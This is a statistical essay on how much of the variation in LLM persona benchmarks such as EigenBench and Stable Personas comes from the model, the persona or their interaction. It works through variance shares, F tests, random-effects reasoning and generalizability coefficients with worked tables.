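| Two by two | Raw scores | 64% | 29% | 7% |
| Two by two | Logarithms | 72% | 28% | 0% |
| Three by three | Raw scores | 17.6% | 70.6% | 11.8% |
| Three by three | Logarithms | 15.2% | 70.7% | 14.1% |

Most of this comes from B's drop to 2 as the business persona. On a logarithmic scale, the step from 3 to 2 is as large as the step from 6 to 4, so a one-point difference is larger between low scores.

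Some interactions remain on every scale that preserves the order of the scores. For example, model B scores higher than C with the neutral persona (5 to 4) but lower with the business persona (2 to 3). Every such scale keeps this reversal, so none can reduce the interaction to zero. The interaction share counts both reversals and gaps that only widen or narrow, but reversals matter much more for whether models keep their ranking.

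A third option is to split the strengths from the Bradley-Terry model, before EigenBench converts them into trust scores. The difficulty is that each judge has its own strengths for all the cells, so in general there are 25 different splits, one for each judge. The problem goes away if the fit uses a single number per cell instead of a list. The logarithm of the strength is then the judge's number times the cell's number, and because multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't affect the shares, every judge gives the same split. Chang and colleagues found that one number per cell captured most of what the verdicts had to tell, which makes this a practical choice. (It says nothing about the size of the interaction. Twenty-five cells can lie on a single line in any arrangement at all.)

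With longer lists, it would be a mistake to split the fitted lists $v_j$ directly, entry by entry, because the shares would depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. The verdicts determine only the products of judge lenses and dispositions, so multiplying an entry by a constant in every disposition and dividing it by the same constant in every lens can change the shares but leaves every prediction the same.

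Ties make the trust scores less spread out than the strengths. Suppose one cell has a strength of 4, the other 24 have a strength of 1, and the judge's tie propensity is 1. In EigenBench's formula, the numerator is 4 + 24 = 28 for the strong cell and 1 + 12.5 = 13.5 for each of the others, so a cell four times as strong gets only about twice the trust. The fitted tie propensities in the persona experiment ran from 0.34 to 2.27, and over that range the ratio falls from 2.3 to 2.0. Trust is therefore roughly proportional to the square root of strength here. Taking a square root halves the logarithm, which doesn't change the shares, so the logarithms of trust and strength should give fairly similar splits, while raw trust scores give a different one.

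The right scale depends on the question. A raw trust score is the chance that a cell wins the next turn in the chair, so someone interested in that chance should split the raw scores. I expect most statisticians would prefer logarithms for testing whether a model's advantage survives a change of persona, because the Bradley-Terry model is based on ratios of strengths. Raw scores also can't fall below zero. If a persona makes all five models do badly, their raw scores bunch together near zero, and the differences between them add almost nothing to the variance, even if the judges could easily tell the models apart.

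Because trust scores add up to 1, a falling score is not evidence that a model has become less kind. If B's score of 6 in the two-by-two table became 12, the total would rise from 12 to 18, and the other three trust scores would each fall by a third even though those answers hadn't changed. This doesn't distort the shares within a run, because dividing by the total rescales every cell equally. But it does make the errors negatively correlated, since overrating one cell by chance lowers the others. With 25 cells, the correlation between any two errors is only −1/24, or about −0.04, if all the errors have the same variance and every pair is equally correlated.

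### What the 25 scores would settle

The three-way split for EigenBench is unpublished. Chang and colleagues show the 25 trust scores in a figure without listing the numbers, and their slides give only the two percentages, labelled "from persona pre-prompts" and "from model choice". The paper reports that the kindest combination is Gemini 2.5 Pro with the empathetic persona. Gemini also came first in the run without personas, so this is about what one would expect if the interaction were small, but one combination out of 25 is weak evidence.

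It is possible to work out how much depends on the missing number. Take any two personas and ask how well the five models' scores under one correlate with their scores under the other. A correlation near 1 means that the models keep their places, and a correlation near 0 means that a result under one persona is useless for predicting the next. Write $M$ for the model's share, $I$ for the combined share of interaction and noise, and $P$ for the number of personas. If the models' scores are about equally spread out under every persona, the average correlation is

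$$\bar r=\frac{M-\dfrac{I}{P-1}}{M+I}$$

The denominator accounts for the differences between models under any one persona, which come from both their main effects and their interactions. Two personas have only the main effects in common. The numerator includes a subtraction because a model's interactions sum to zero, so a positive interaction under one persona must be offset by negative interactions under others. In the three-by-three table, the formula gives 0.40. The actual correlations are 0.87 between neutral and warm, 0.50 between neutral and business, and zero between warm and business. Their average is 0.46, a little above the formula's result, because the scores are more spread out under the warm persona than under the other two.

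With EigenBench's 21% and five personas, the possibilities are these:

| Interaction and noise | Persona main effect | Average correlation between personas |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 79% | 1.00 |
| 5% | 74% | 0.76 |
| 20% | 59% | 0.39 |
| 40% | 39% | 0.18 |
| 79% | 0% | 0.01 |

Every row is compatible with the published result. The last row is very unlikely, since several of the personas ask for kindness or compassion and presumably raise the scores of all five models. But an interaction share of 20% wouldn't be surprising, and it would already make the claim that models "show consistent dispositions" look doubtful, at least if "consistent" means that the models keep their ranking. With a share of 5%, the claim would be well supported.

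## Choosing the models, the personas and their wording

The test's designer chooses how strong the personas are, and that choice alone can make the model's share of the variance large or small. In the earlier three-by-three table, the model accounted for 17.6% of the variance. If each persona's effect were doubled and the models' effects stayed the same, the warm persona would add four points instead of two, and the business persona would take away four.

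| | Neutral | Warm | Business | Mean for the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 6 | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Model B | 5 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Model C | 4 | 7 | 1 | 4 |
| Mean for the persona | 5 | 9 | 1 | 5 |

The models are exactly as far apart in every column as before. But because effects are squared, doubling the persona effects raises the persona's sum of squares from 24 to 96. The model's sum of squares stays at 6 and the interaction's at 4, so the total is now 106 and the model's share drops to 5.7%. Halving the original persona effects would instead raise the model's share to 37.5% (6 of 16).

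It helps to also calculate the model's share with the persona's main effect left out of the total. The model then accounts for 6 of the remaining 10, or 60%, in all three versions of the table. The average correlation between personas depends only on this ratio and the number of personas, so it stays the same too.

### What EigenBench's prompts ask for

Chang and colleagues wanted a "diversity of positive personas" of the sort that people might use in practice. The prompts ask for the following:

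| Persona | What the prompt asks for |
|---|---|
| Neutral | Nothing (there is no text) |
| Utilitarian | A "helpful and kind assistant" who seeks the most happiness and the least suffering, and considers everyone's well-being |
| Taoist | Simplicity, calm and non-interference, with "gentle and kind guidance" |
| Empathetic | Compassion, warmth and support, and an effort to comfort everyone who asks for help |
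| Corporate | Efficiency, measurable results and business priorities, in a clear and respectful tone |

The judges scored the answers for kindness. One criterion favours the answer that shows compassion, which the empathetic prompt tells the model to show. Another favours the answer that considers everybody affected, as the utilitarian prompt instructs. The answering models never see these criteria, but three of the five prompts contain much of the same guidance. The corporate prompt emphasises results and priorities instead, though it still tells the model to be courteous.

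So a good deal of the 79% probably measures whether models become kinder when a prompt tells them to be kind. This makes the 21% hard to interpret, because the size of the model's share depends on the instructions it is compared with. An openly rude persona would have spread the scores further apart. In a separate experiment, Chang and colleagues gave a single model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, the personas of 20 historical figures. The judges found Martin Luther King the kindest and Lenin and Nietzsche the least kind. If these three had been among the five personas, the persona's share would very likely have been higher than 79%, and it would have been lower with five slightly different office assistants.

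### Personas that have nothing to do with the trait

One could also choose personas that don't mention the trait. For kindness, these might be an assistant who specialises in gardening and another who loves trains. They test whether a model's tendency persists through an ordinary change of setting, which is what the operator of an airline's assistant mostly wants to know. Personas that are told to be kind or blunt test whether the tendency persists when the prompt directly tries to change it. A model could easily pass one test and fail the other.

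*The Librarian Who Refused to Code* (2026) uses an unrelated persona as a control. Two models wrote code for 12 tasks, five times each, under four conditions: no persona, a senior engineer who cares about structure, a minimalist engineer at a startup, and a research librarian. The librarian's biography is about as long as the engineers' but contains nothing about engineering. If the code changes as much for the librarian as for the engineers, the cause may be the presence of any long biography rather than the engineering content of the engineers' biographies.

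It is hard to keep a trait out of a persona's biography. The minimalist engineer's text mentions that his code tends to be short, and the researchers treat this remark as a confound because it hints at the style they were measuring. Kindness would be even harder to keep out, since words like "nurse" and "debt collector" suggest how kind someone is. A simple precaution is to have several people rate the persona texts for the trait before any model answers questions.

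It is best to include both kinds of persona and calculate the split separately for each, because a pooled percentage depends on how many of each kind the researcher happened to write.

### Which models, and whose

The choice of models matters in the same way. If a researcher tested only two of the three models in the original table, the model's share would be 5.5% with A and B, 7.0% with B and C, and 37.5% with A and C.

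*Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* provides a real example from a simulated social network that used five models. In runs that mixed two models, an agent's model explained 10.2% of the variance in how many comments the agent's posts attracted. Leaving out every run with GLM-4 lowered this share to 2.3%, and leaving out every run with Magistral-Small raised it to 25.2%.

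The share also rose with the number of models in the mix, from 10.2% with two to 15.6% with three and 31.7% with four. The paper interprets this as the model's influence growing with the number of models. But part of the rise may come from which models were included. Every four-model run contained both gpt-oss-20b, which generally attracted the most comments, and Magistral-Small, which attracted the fewest. Only one of the ten possible pairs of the five models contains both.

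EigenBench took one model from each of five developers. Versions from a single developer can differ almost as much as models from different developers, depending on the versions. When Chang and colleagues scored six models without personas, Claude 4 Sonnet got 1543 and the older and smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku got 1420, a gap of 123 Elo points. The four models from other developers in that run spanned 146 points. Two successive releases of the same size might well be closer together.

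The right set of models depends on the claim. Comparing developers requires a comparable model from each. Checking whether an update changed an assistant's character requires the old and new versions under the same personas. If a set includes both several developers and several versions from one developer, the analysis should separate variation between developers from variation between one developer's versions. For example, the 37 models in EigenBench's largest run, which had no personas, include four versions of Claude Sonnet and six models from OpenAI. Models from one developer probably share much of their training, so the 37 are not independent examples.

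Models also differ in how far they take on a persona. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) sampled three texts for each persona from each model and measured seven features of the language. Differences between personas accounted for about half of the variation on average for the small model Qwen3-4B, but only 17% for MiniMax-M2-Her. The rest was variation between texts written under the same persona. In a test made up of models like MiniMax-M2-Her, the persona would therefore account for a small share of the variation. Most of the rest would be noise, so the small share would not show that these models have strong characters of their own.

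### A model share of 2.6%

*Stable Personas*, from January 2026, reports a far smaller share for the model than EigenBench does. It tests whether language models can reliably play human research subjects, using attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) as the test case. The personas were adults with high, moderate or low levels of ADHD symptoms, and a fourth condition had no persona. Each persona came in three formats: a description in words, a version with ratings out of 7, and a reordered paraphrase of the description.

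Seven models each wrote an account of a typical workday, 50 times for every combination of persona and format, which gave 3,473 usable conversations. The model then filled in a standard questionnaire about its own symptoms, with a total score from 0 to 36. Three of the seven models (Claude, GPT 5.1 and Gemini) also served as raters. They filled in the observer's version of the questionnaire after reading the account, without seeing the persona prompt. (Five psychologists rated 20 of the accounts, and their average scores agreed closely with those of the language models.)

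| Source | Observer ratings | Self-reports |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | 89.5% | 92.3% |
| Model | 2.6% | 0.3% |
| Prompt format | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Residual | 7.2% | 6.8% |

From this, *Stable Personas* concludes that persona expression generalises across models. The average observer ratings for each model give a different impression:

| | No persona | Low | Moderate | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 18.8 |
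| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 18.0 | 21.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5.1 | 0.0 | 16.6 | 22.3 |
| GPT 5.1 | 2.2 | 0.1 | 18.6 | 22.2 |
| GPT OSS 120B | 0.3 | 2.0 | 14.9 | 17.9 |
| Grok 4.1 | 2.1 | 0.0 | 17.5 | 20.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.0 | 0.3 | 13.6 | 16.5 |

With the moderate persona, Claude scores 10.0 and GPT 5.1 scores 18.6. Changing the prompt from moderate to high raises the average score by 4.4 points, about half the gap between the two models. GPT 5.1 with the moderate prompt seems to show nearly as many symptoms as Claude with the high one. The choice of model would matter a great deal to anyone using them to simulate patients with moderate ADHD.

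The analysis of self-reports also obscures large differences between models. It attributed 0.3% of the variation in scores to the model, yet without a persona, DeepSeek averaged 7.9 and Claude averaged 17.9.

One reason the model's share is so small is that the statistical model behind the percentages has terms for the persona, the model and the format, but none for the interaction between persona and model. If Claude plays the moderate persona unusually mildly, most of that difference ends up in the residual, together with the noise. When the 28 cell averages in the table are weighted equally, the persona accounts for 95.1% of the variance between them, the model for 2.1% and the interaction for 2.8%. The interaction is therefore larger than the model's main effect, and little of it can be noise, since most cells average about 150 conversations.

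The larger reason is the choice of personas. A person with hardly any symptoms is bound to score close to zero, so the low persona leaves the models almost no room to differ. The accounts written without a persona also score low. The gap between these two conditions and the moderate and high personas produces nearly all of the variance. If the researchers had tested only the moderate and high personas, the model would account for 47% of the variance in the same table, the persona for 44% and their interaction for 9%. The models also stay in a fairly similar order across these two personas, with a correlation of 0.70.

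Leaving the persona's main effect out of the total reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The model accounts for 42% of what remains with all four columns and 84% with only the moderate and high ones. A real persona that pushes every model to the bottom of the scale erases the differences between models, which doubling a persona's effect in the calculation would not do.

The 0.6% for format is misleading in a similar way. For the moderate persona, the average observer rating was 13.4 when the prompt gave ratings out of 7 and 17.6 when it gave a description in words. For the high persona, the prompt with ratings had the higher average, 20.7 compared with 19.9, so the two differences partly cancel in the format's main effect. I also doubt that the formats were as equivalent as the researchers intended, because the moderate prompt with ratings calls the symptoms "mild" and the person generally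 functional, and the description in words does neither.

### Personas fade during a conversation

In a second experiment, the same seven models talked with a neutral partner for 18 turns, and the raters scored the conversation at turns 6, 12 and 18. The models' self-reports barely changed. The observer ratings fell from 17.5 to 14.0 for the high persona and from 13.2 to 10.8 for the moderate one, but rose slightly for the low persona and for no persona.

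Some models lost much more of the persona than others. With the high persona, GPT 5.1 dropped by 5.5 points and Llama by 4.8, but Claude dropped by 1.6 and Gemini by 1.3. Fading can also widen a gap between models. In the workday accounts, GPT 5.1 had expressed the moderate persona much more strongly than Claude. In the conversations, Claude was already slightly ahead at turn 6 (14.5 against 13.4), and its lead had grown by turn 18 (13.8 against 8.7).

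*Stable Personas* mentions other possible causes of the decline. The conversation may have drifted away from topics that bring out symptoms, the partner gave the models little to react to, and the raters may judge long texts differently from short ones. Even so, a test that collects a single answer to each question, as EigenBench does, measures the persona right after the system prompt. Its split of scores between model and persona may not apply to the twentieth message of a chat.

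### Nearly the same models, a different task

Several of the same researchers also ran a creativity study, and they collected the data for both studies in December 2025. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to think of uses for a plastic bottle. The 12 include all seven from the ADHD study, with DeepSeek in its reasoning version. Each model answered each of ten prompts 100 times, for 12,000 answers. An automatic system scored the originality of the ideas from 1 to 5, and the researchers also counted the ideas, a measure psychologists call fluency.

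| Source | Originality | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Interaction | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Variation between repeated answers | 10.6% | 33.7% |

The model's share is 41% for one outcome and 51% for the other, compared with 2.6% for the observer ratings of ADHD. The choice of models can't explain most of this difference, since the two studies used largely the same models but measured different traits and used different prompts.

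These are task prompts, and only one of the ten assigns a persona. Others add an example answer, a warning against generic ideas or an instruction to think step by step. Four are the plainest prompt with a small change, such as a rewording, a formatting rule, a new order or some typing errors, and they scored about the same as the original for originality. The plainest prompt and these four near-duplicates make up half the set, which lowers the prompt's share. Replacing the four with more distinct prompts would probably have raised it.

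The prompt explains just 4% of the variation in fluency, which is unsurprising because none of the prompts asked for a large number of ideas. The models differed widely, with Gemini 3 Pro listing about 14 ideas on average and GPT 5.1 and GPT 5.2 listing more than 150. In EigenBench, by contrast, several prompts asked for the trait that the judges were scoring.

The one persona prompt describes the model as the most creative person on the planet. The variance between models was three times as high with this prompt as with the plainest one (0.112 against 0.037). Grok 4.1 ranked first with the persona but as low as eleventh with other prompts, while Gemini 3 Pro ranked first or second with all ten. Assigning a persona with the trait being measured can therefore widen the differences between models as well as push them all to one end of the scale, so it isn't safe to guess whether EigenBench's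 kind prompts raised or lowered the 21%.

Even with the same models, the share of variance explained by the model can differ widely between outcomes. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) tested the memory of six models. The model accounted for 49% of the variance in recognition accuracy, 36% in a measure of hallucination, and 4% in ratings of how related things were. The paper notes that six models are too few for precise estimates and that its results apply only to those six.

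### Several wordings for each persona

EigenBench describes each persona in only one paragraph, so its taoist scores can't show how much of the effect comes from Taoism and how much from the wording. For instance, the taoist paragraph contains the word "non-interference". One model might take it as a reason to give brief, detached answers, and another might ignore it. The difference would count as an interaction between the model and the taoist persona, even though it came from one word that another writer might have left out.

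Suppose the models score 8 on average with one description of a warm persona and 6 with another, and 3 and 5 with two descriptions of a business persona. A researcher who wrote only one description of each persona could find a gap as large as 5 points or as small as 1, depending on the wording. With two descriptions of each, the personas average 7 and 4, and the spread within each persona shows how far to trust that 3-point gap.

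Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) measured how much such details matter when models fill in personality questionnaires (*The Unsampled Truth*). They took five personas and wrote each in five ways. They also wrote five versions of the instructions, of each questionnaire item and of the answer labels (such as 1 to 5 or A to E), which makes 3,125 prompts per item. For many items, the changes that were supposed to make no difference explained more of the variation than the choice of persona did, even in the largest of the 13 models.

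In most models, though, changing the instructions or the option labels moved the answers more than rewording the persona did. This makes the wording of EigenBench's persona paragraphs less of a concern than the rest of its prompt, where the same instruction to respond in character appeared in all 25 cells. A careful design would vary that instruction too. The evidence comes from small open models answering multiple-choice questions, and larger models writing free text may be less sensitive.

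Paraphrases can also change the persona by accident. One persona in Schwager and colleagues' study is a 28-year-old who loves photography and yoga and sometimes puts off reviewing her finances. One rewording describes her as struggling under "the heavy weight of economic pressure". That makes her a different person, so a model that answers differently for her isn't being inconsistent. Someone other than the writer should check that all the versions describe the same character.

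A study of complaints to banks shows what happens when there are too few versions. Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, had two language models rewrite 1,000 complaints in the styles of 36 kinds of people, who differed in age, education, income and where they lived. Another model then estimated the probability that each complaint deserved money. Here the persona is the complainant's way of writing, not a system prompt, but the design problem is the same. These are the shares of the variation between versions of the same complaint:

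| Source | Share |
|---|---|
| Persona effects that both rewriting models produced | 1.6% |
| Which model did the rewriting | 47% |
| Combination of complaint, persona and rewriting model | 39% |
| Order of the answer options, and noise | 12% |

Each rewriting model wrote only one version of a complaint for each persona. The 39% could come from the accidental wording of those versions, or from persona effects that appear with one rewriter and not the other. Priest thinks it is mostly wording but says the design can't separate the two. A second version from the same rewriter would have separated them.

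The 47% is a reason to be careful about who writes the prompts. A single model wrote all of EigenBench's persona paragraphs, so its habits appear in every persona that has any text. It would be better to have several people or models each write a version of every persona.

A study can use three paragraphs per persona and still keep 25 cells by drawing one of the three at random for each question, as long as all five models receive the same one. The effects of particular wordings then tend to average out, and their size can be estimated if the study records which paragraph went with which question. Giving each paragraph its own cells would instead turn 25 cells into 75 and raise the number of possible pairs of answers from 300 to 2,775 for each question.

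### What to write down before the test

Someone who has seen the scores can get almost any split between model and persona by dropping a persona or a model, usually with a respectable reason. For example, a researcher could drop the low ADHD persona because nearly every model scores zero with it. That may be a good argument, but it is more convincing if made before seeing the data. Priest filed the main hypotheses in a public record before testing them on new complaints, and labelled the variance split as an analysis added afterwards.

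The record for a new version of EigenBench's experiment should start with a claim that a test can support or refute, such as "The leading assistants of five developers differ in kindness under prompts that don't mention kindness." The claim determines most of the other choices. The record should then list the exact version of each model, the date and the settings. Haase and colleagues point out that what they call the model also includes the provider's default settings and any hidden system prompt, which can change without notice.

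The record should next include the full persona texts, grouped by whether they touch on kindness, with the name of each version's author and the result of the check that the versions match. The number of personas to include depends on how broadly the claim is meant to apply. The record should also include the rest of the system prompt, the source of the questions, and the turn of the conversation at which the judges will read the answers.

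Finally, it should state the formula for the split, with a separate term for the interaction between model and persona, and whether that formula applies to raw trust scores or their logarithms. It should also state what will happen if a model refuses to play one of the personas.

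## Testing whether model differences carry over to new personas

Suppose Gemini 2.5 Pro has a higher average trust score than Grok 4 over EigenBench's five personas. The gap could be due to measurement error, in which case it would shrink or vanish if the same 25 cells were scored again. It could also be real for those five personas but disappear with the next five. Collecting more verdicts reduces measurement error, but only testing more personas can show whether the gap carries over. That test is needed because a claim that tendencies persist across prompts applies to prompts nobody has tried yet.

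### How repeatable the trust scores are

Chang and colleagues measured repeatability in their largest run, with 37 models, no personas and 140,000 comparisons. They drew two random sets of $s$ comparisons that had none in common, computed trust scores from each set, and added up the absolute differences between the two lists of scores. They did this 20 times at each size and fitted a curve to the averages:

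$$\text{instability}=10.758\times s^{-0.528}$$

Because trust scores add up to 1, the instability equals the average disagreement about a score divided by the average score. It is 0.083, or about 8%, with 10,000 comparisons in each set, and 3% with 70,000. Halving it takes nearly four times as many comparisons, which is about what we would expect from random error.

The paper doesn't report how many comparisons were made for the 25 persona cells. If there were 10,000 and the curve applies to them, noise was probably a small part of the variance. A disagreement of 8% between two lists means noise gives each list a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of about 7% of the average score. The trust scores of the five models without personas had a standard deviation of about 30%. If the 25 cells varied at least that much, noise made up at most about 6% of their variance.

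That estimate is optimistic. The curve comes from a different set of models and partly from different questions. The estimate also leaves out the variation due to which questions were chosen, because both sets of comparisons use the same questions and often the same answers.

More verdicts can make an interval more misleading for a reader who wants to generalise. Messing (2026) simulated this in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, using matches from Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers. The target was the average result over three judges and five wordings of the judging prompt, but each simulated study used only one judge and one wording. With 100 matches, the studies' 95% intervals contained the target reasonably often. With 2,000 matches, they contained it only 78% of the time, because they had narrowed around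 the result for one judge and one wording. A very large run with only five personas has the same weakness, because its interval can narrow around the result for those five.

### What chance alone would produce

The model's 21% share of the variation in EigenBench is not much more than the 16.7% expected from chance. If neither the model nor the persona mattered and the 25 scores were independent random numbers, the five models' averages would still differ a little, so the model's share wouldn't be zero. Its average size depends on the *degrees of freedom*, the number of values that can vary freely. Given the overall mean, 24 of the 25 scores can vary freely, and so can 4 of the 5 model averages. Noise spreads evenly over the degrees of freedom, so on average the model's share is 4/24, or 16.7%.

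The *F statistic* divides the model's variation per degree of freedom by the remaining variation per degree of freedom:

$$F=\frac{0.21/4}{0.79/20}=1.33$$

Noise alone gives values around 1. If the noise follows a bell curve, then with five models it produces a model share of 21% or more about 29% of the time. The share would have to exceed 36% for chance to produce one that large less than 5% of the time, the usual threshold for significance.

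The raw share is therefore too high as an estimate, especially in small samples (Okada, 2016, *Negative estimate of variance-accounted-for effect size*). One standard correction, epsilon squared, subtracts the share that noise would contribute. For EigenBench, that share is 4 × 0.79/20, or 15.8%, which leaves about 5% for the model.

But this calculation is too harsh, because it treats the whole 79% as noise. Much of that probably comes from personas that raise or lower all five models' scores together. In the earlier three-by-three table, for example, doubling the persona effects lowers F from 0.64 to 0.18, even though the models stay exactly as far apart in every column.

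### Comparing models under the same persona

Because the design is crossed, a persona that raises all the scores equally can't create a difference between the models' averages. Only the interaction and the noise can do that by accident. The fairer test therefore compares the model's variation with the interaction and noise, and leaves the persona's main effect out. With five models and five personas, the interaction has (5 − 1) × (5 − 1) = 16 degrees of freedom. Writing $I$ for the combined share of interaction and noise, we get

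$$F=\frac{0.21/4}{I/16}=\frac{0.84}{I}$$

The answer depends on how much of the 79% is the persona's main effect, a figure that remains unpublished.

| Persona main effect | Interaction and noise | F | Chance of an F this large from noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 49% | 1.7 | 20% |
| 55% | 24% | 3.5 | 3% |
| 70% | 9% | 9.3 | 0.04% |

F has to exceed 3.0 to be significant at the 5% level, which it does if the persona's main effect is more than about 51% of the total variance, or roughly two-thirds of the 79%. This is quite possible with prompts that ask for kindness. The same correction as before, but with only the interaction and noise as error, gives a model share of 9%, 15% or 19% in the three cases.

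In the three-by-three table, F is 3, and doubling the persona effects doesn't change it. Chance alone would give an F of 3 or more 16% of the time, because a table this small has only 2 and 4 degrees of freedom. Model A scores higher than model C under all three personas, but this is weak evidence that the difference would carry over to new ones.

### Treating the personas as a sample

The interaction is the right comparison only if the five personas represent a larger set. Statisticians call a factor *fixed* if the conclusions concern only the levels tested, and *random* if those levels represent others that could have been tested instead. Rocha, Holbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond classical metrics*, give the example of three laboratory tasks that measure a brain response. A researcher who cares only about those three should treat them as fixed, but one who sees them as examples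 of many possible tasks can treat them as random.

The choice can change the result. Suppose the three-by-three table has two runs per cell, and the runs in each cell differ by only 0.1 points. Dividing each sum of squares by its degrees of freedom gives 6 for the model, 2 for the interaction and 0.005 for the noise. A researcher interested only in these three personas compares the model with the noise and gets an F of 1,200, so the models clearly differ on those personas. A researcher interested in other personas compares the model with the interaction and gets an F of 3, the same as before, because measuring more precisely doesn't make the three personas more representative.

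The University of Toronto lecture notes *Analysis of two factor experiments* derive the rule. If the interactions are random, they add the same expected amount to the model's figure (the 6 here) as to the interaction's figure (the 2). If the model's figure is systematically larger, the difference must then come from the model's main effect.

In 1973, the psychologist Herbert Clark described a mistake in experiments on language that he called the *language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. Researchers treat the particular words or sentences in an experiment as if they were the only ones of interest, then draw conclusions about language in general. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) applies the idea to tests of language models. Researchers can make the same mistake with personas if they treat the ones they tested as the only ones of interest, then draw conclusions about personas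 in general.

Messing shows why this matters with a real leaderboard for agents that carry out tasks on a computer. Each agent runs inside a harness, the software that supplies its system prompt and tools. The leaderboard's published intervals count only the variation between reruns of the same 89 tasks, and they don't overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing added the variation in how models respond to different harnesses, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs. This model-by-harness interaction plays much the same role as the model-by-persona interaction here.

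Models can be treated as fixed effects even if personas are random effects. Messing treats models as fixed because researchers usually choose them on purpose, and *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) does the same, with questions as the random factor. Treating models as fixed suits a claim about five named assistants. *Stable Personas* does the reverse, treating the ADHD personas as fixed and the models as random. This makes sense for a study of particular symptom levels, but testing the hypothesis behind EigenBench requires random personas.

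EigenBench did not choose its personas at random, so the test can at most support a conclusion about other positive personas in a similar style.

### Where trust scores strain the assumptions

The F test assumes that the errors in the cells are independent and equally variable. The errors in trust scores are slightly correlated because the scores add up to 1, but this doesn't affect F if every pair of errors has the same correlation. The correlation then scales all the differences between scores by the same factor, which cancels out in F.

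Errors that affect one model's whole row are more serious. The 25 cells also act as judges, and if a model's cells give higher scores to its own style, all five of its scores can rise together and look like a model effect. Some personas are also similar. The empathetic and utilitarian prompts both ask for kindness, so a model that responds unusually strongly to one may do so to the other. The five personas then provide less evidence than five independent ones, and the true chance of a large F is higher than the table indicates.

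The assumption that scores vary equally across personas is also doubtful. A 10% error moves a trust score of 0.08 four times as far as a score of 0.02, so the highest-scoring personas can dominate the result. Taking logarithms should reduce this problem, but it doesn't help when a persona pushes every model's score to the bottom of the scale, as the low-symptom persona did in the ADHD study.

### How well the differences would generalise

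An F statistic is evidence against pure chance, but it doesn't directly measure how reliable the ranking is. *Generalizability theory*, which grew out of educational testing, does this with *variance components*, which estimate how much each source would vary in the wider population. *Medical education assessment* (Tavakol and Brennan, 2013) describes three components for students taking an exam: one for the students, one for the questions, and one for the fact that different students find different questions hard. Here the models correspond to the students and the personas to the questions.

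In the three-by-three table, the interaction's sum of squares is 4 with 4 degrees of freedom, so its component, including any noise, is 1. The model's sum of squares is 6 with 2 degrees of freedom, or 3 per degree of freedom. The interaction contributes 1 of this 3. The other 2 is three times the model's component, because each model's average covers three personas, so the model's component is 2/3.

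The *generalizability coefficient* for an average over $P$ personas is

$$G=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{model}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{model}}+\sigma^2_{\text{interaction}}/P}$$

The coefficient is roughly the correlation to expect between the models' averages over one set of $P$ personas and their averages over another set of the same size. For the table's three personas, it is (2/3)/(2/3 + 1/3) = 0.67. Reaching 0.8, a common target, would take six personas. With a single persona, the coefficient is 0.40, which equals the average correlation between personas calculated earlier because the two formulas are equivalent in that case.

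For the number of personas actually tested, the coefficient is simply $1-1/F$. The three possible versions of EigenBench's result therefore give the following, with intervals that rest on the same assumptions as the F test:

| Persona main effect | One persona | Five personas | 90% interval for five | Personas needed for 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.13 | 0.42 | 0 to 0.90 | 28 |
| 55% | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.14 to 0.95 | 8 |
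| 70% | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.68 to 0.98 | 3 |

Although the model's share is 21% in every row, a comparison made under someone else's persona would be almost useless to an operator in the top row and a decent guide in the bottom row.

The formula doesn't include persona main effects. As Rocha and colleagues explain for people and tasks, a condition that shifts everyone's score equally doesn't change their ranking, so it doesn't count as error. The coefficient is therefore a better measure of persistence than the 21%.

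The ADHD ratings in *Stable Personas*, where the model's share was only 2.6%, make the same point with real data. Calculated from the average rating for each model and persona, the coefficient is 0.54 for all four personas and 0.80 for the moderate and high ones alone, even though two personas would normally give a lower figure than four. (Picking those two after seeing the scores flatters the result, so the 0.80 is only an illustration.)

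Persona effects do matter for claims about levels. An operator who wants to know how kind a model will be under an unknown persona, and not just which model will be kinder, needs the *dependability coefficient*, which adds the persona's component to the error. In the three-by-three table, it is 0.30 with three personas, less than half the generalizability coefficient.

With so few models and personas, all these estimates are rough. For example, *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) uses simulated ratings by three language models and estimates the variance component for the models' severity at 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 4.136.

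The estimate can be negative if the models differ less than expected from the interaction alone. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring, follows the usual practice and sets negative components to zero. For shares of variance, Okada recommends reporting the negative number. In simulations with a true share of 1% and 20 observations, more than half of the corrected estimates were negative, and replacing them with zero made the average estimate almost six times too large. Researchers who plan to combine several persona studies should therefore report negative estimates as they are.

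### What repeating the measurement adds

The test for new personas doesn't need to separate interaction from noise, since it uses only their sum. But the two have different remedies, so a researcher who wants a better coefficient has to know which is larger. With $R$ independent runs in each cell, the formula becomes

$$G=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{model}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{model}}+\dfrac{\sigma^2_{\text{interaction}}}{P}+\dfrac{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}{PR}}$$

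More runs reduce only the last term. In the three-by-three table with two runs per cell, the coefficient is 0.67 whether the runs differ by two points or by a tenth of a point. If they differ by two points, the leftover variation is all noise, and ten runs per cell would raise the coefficient to 0.91. If they differ by a tenth of a point, the leftover variation is nearly all interaction, so ten runs would leave the coefficient at 0.67 and only adding new personas would raise it.

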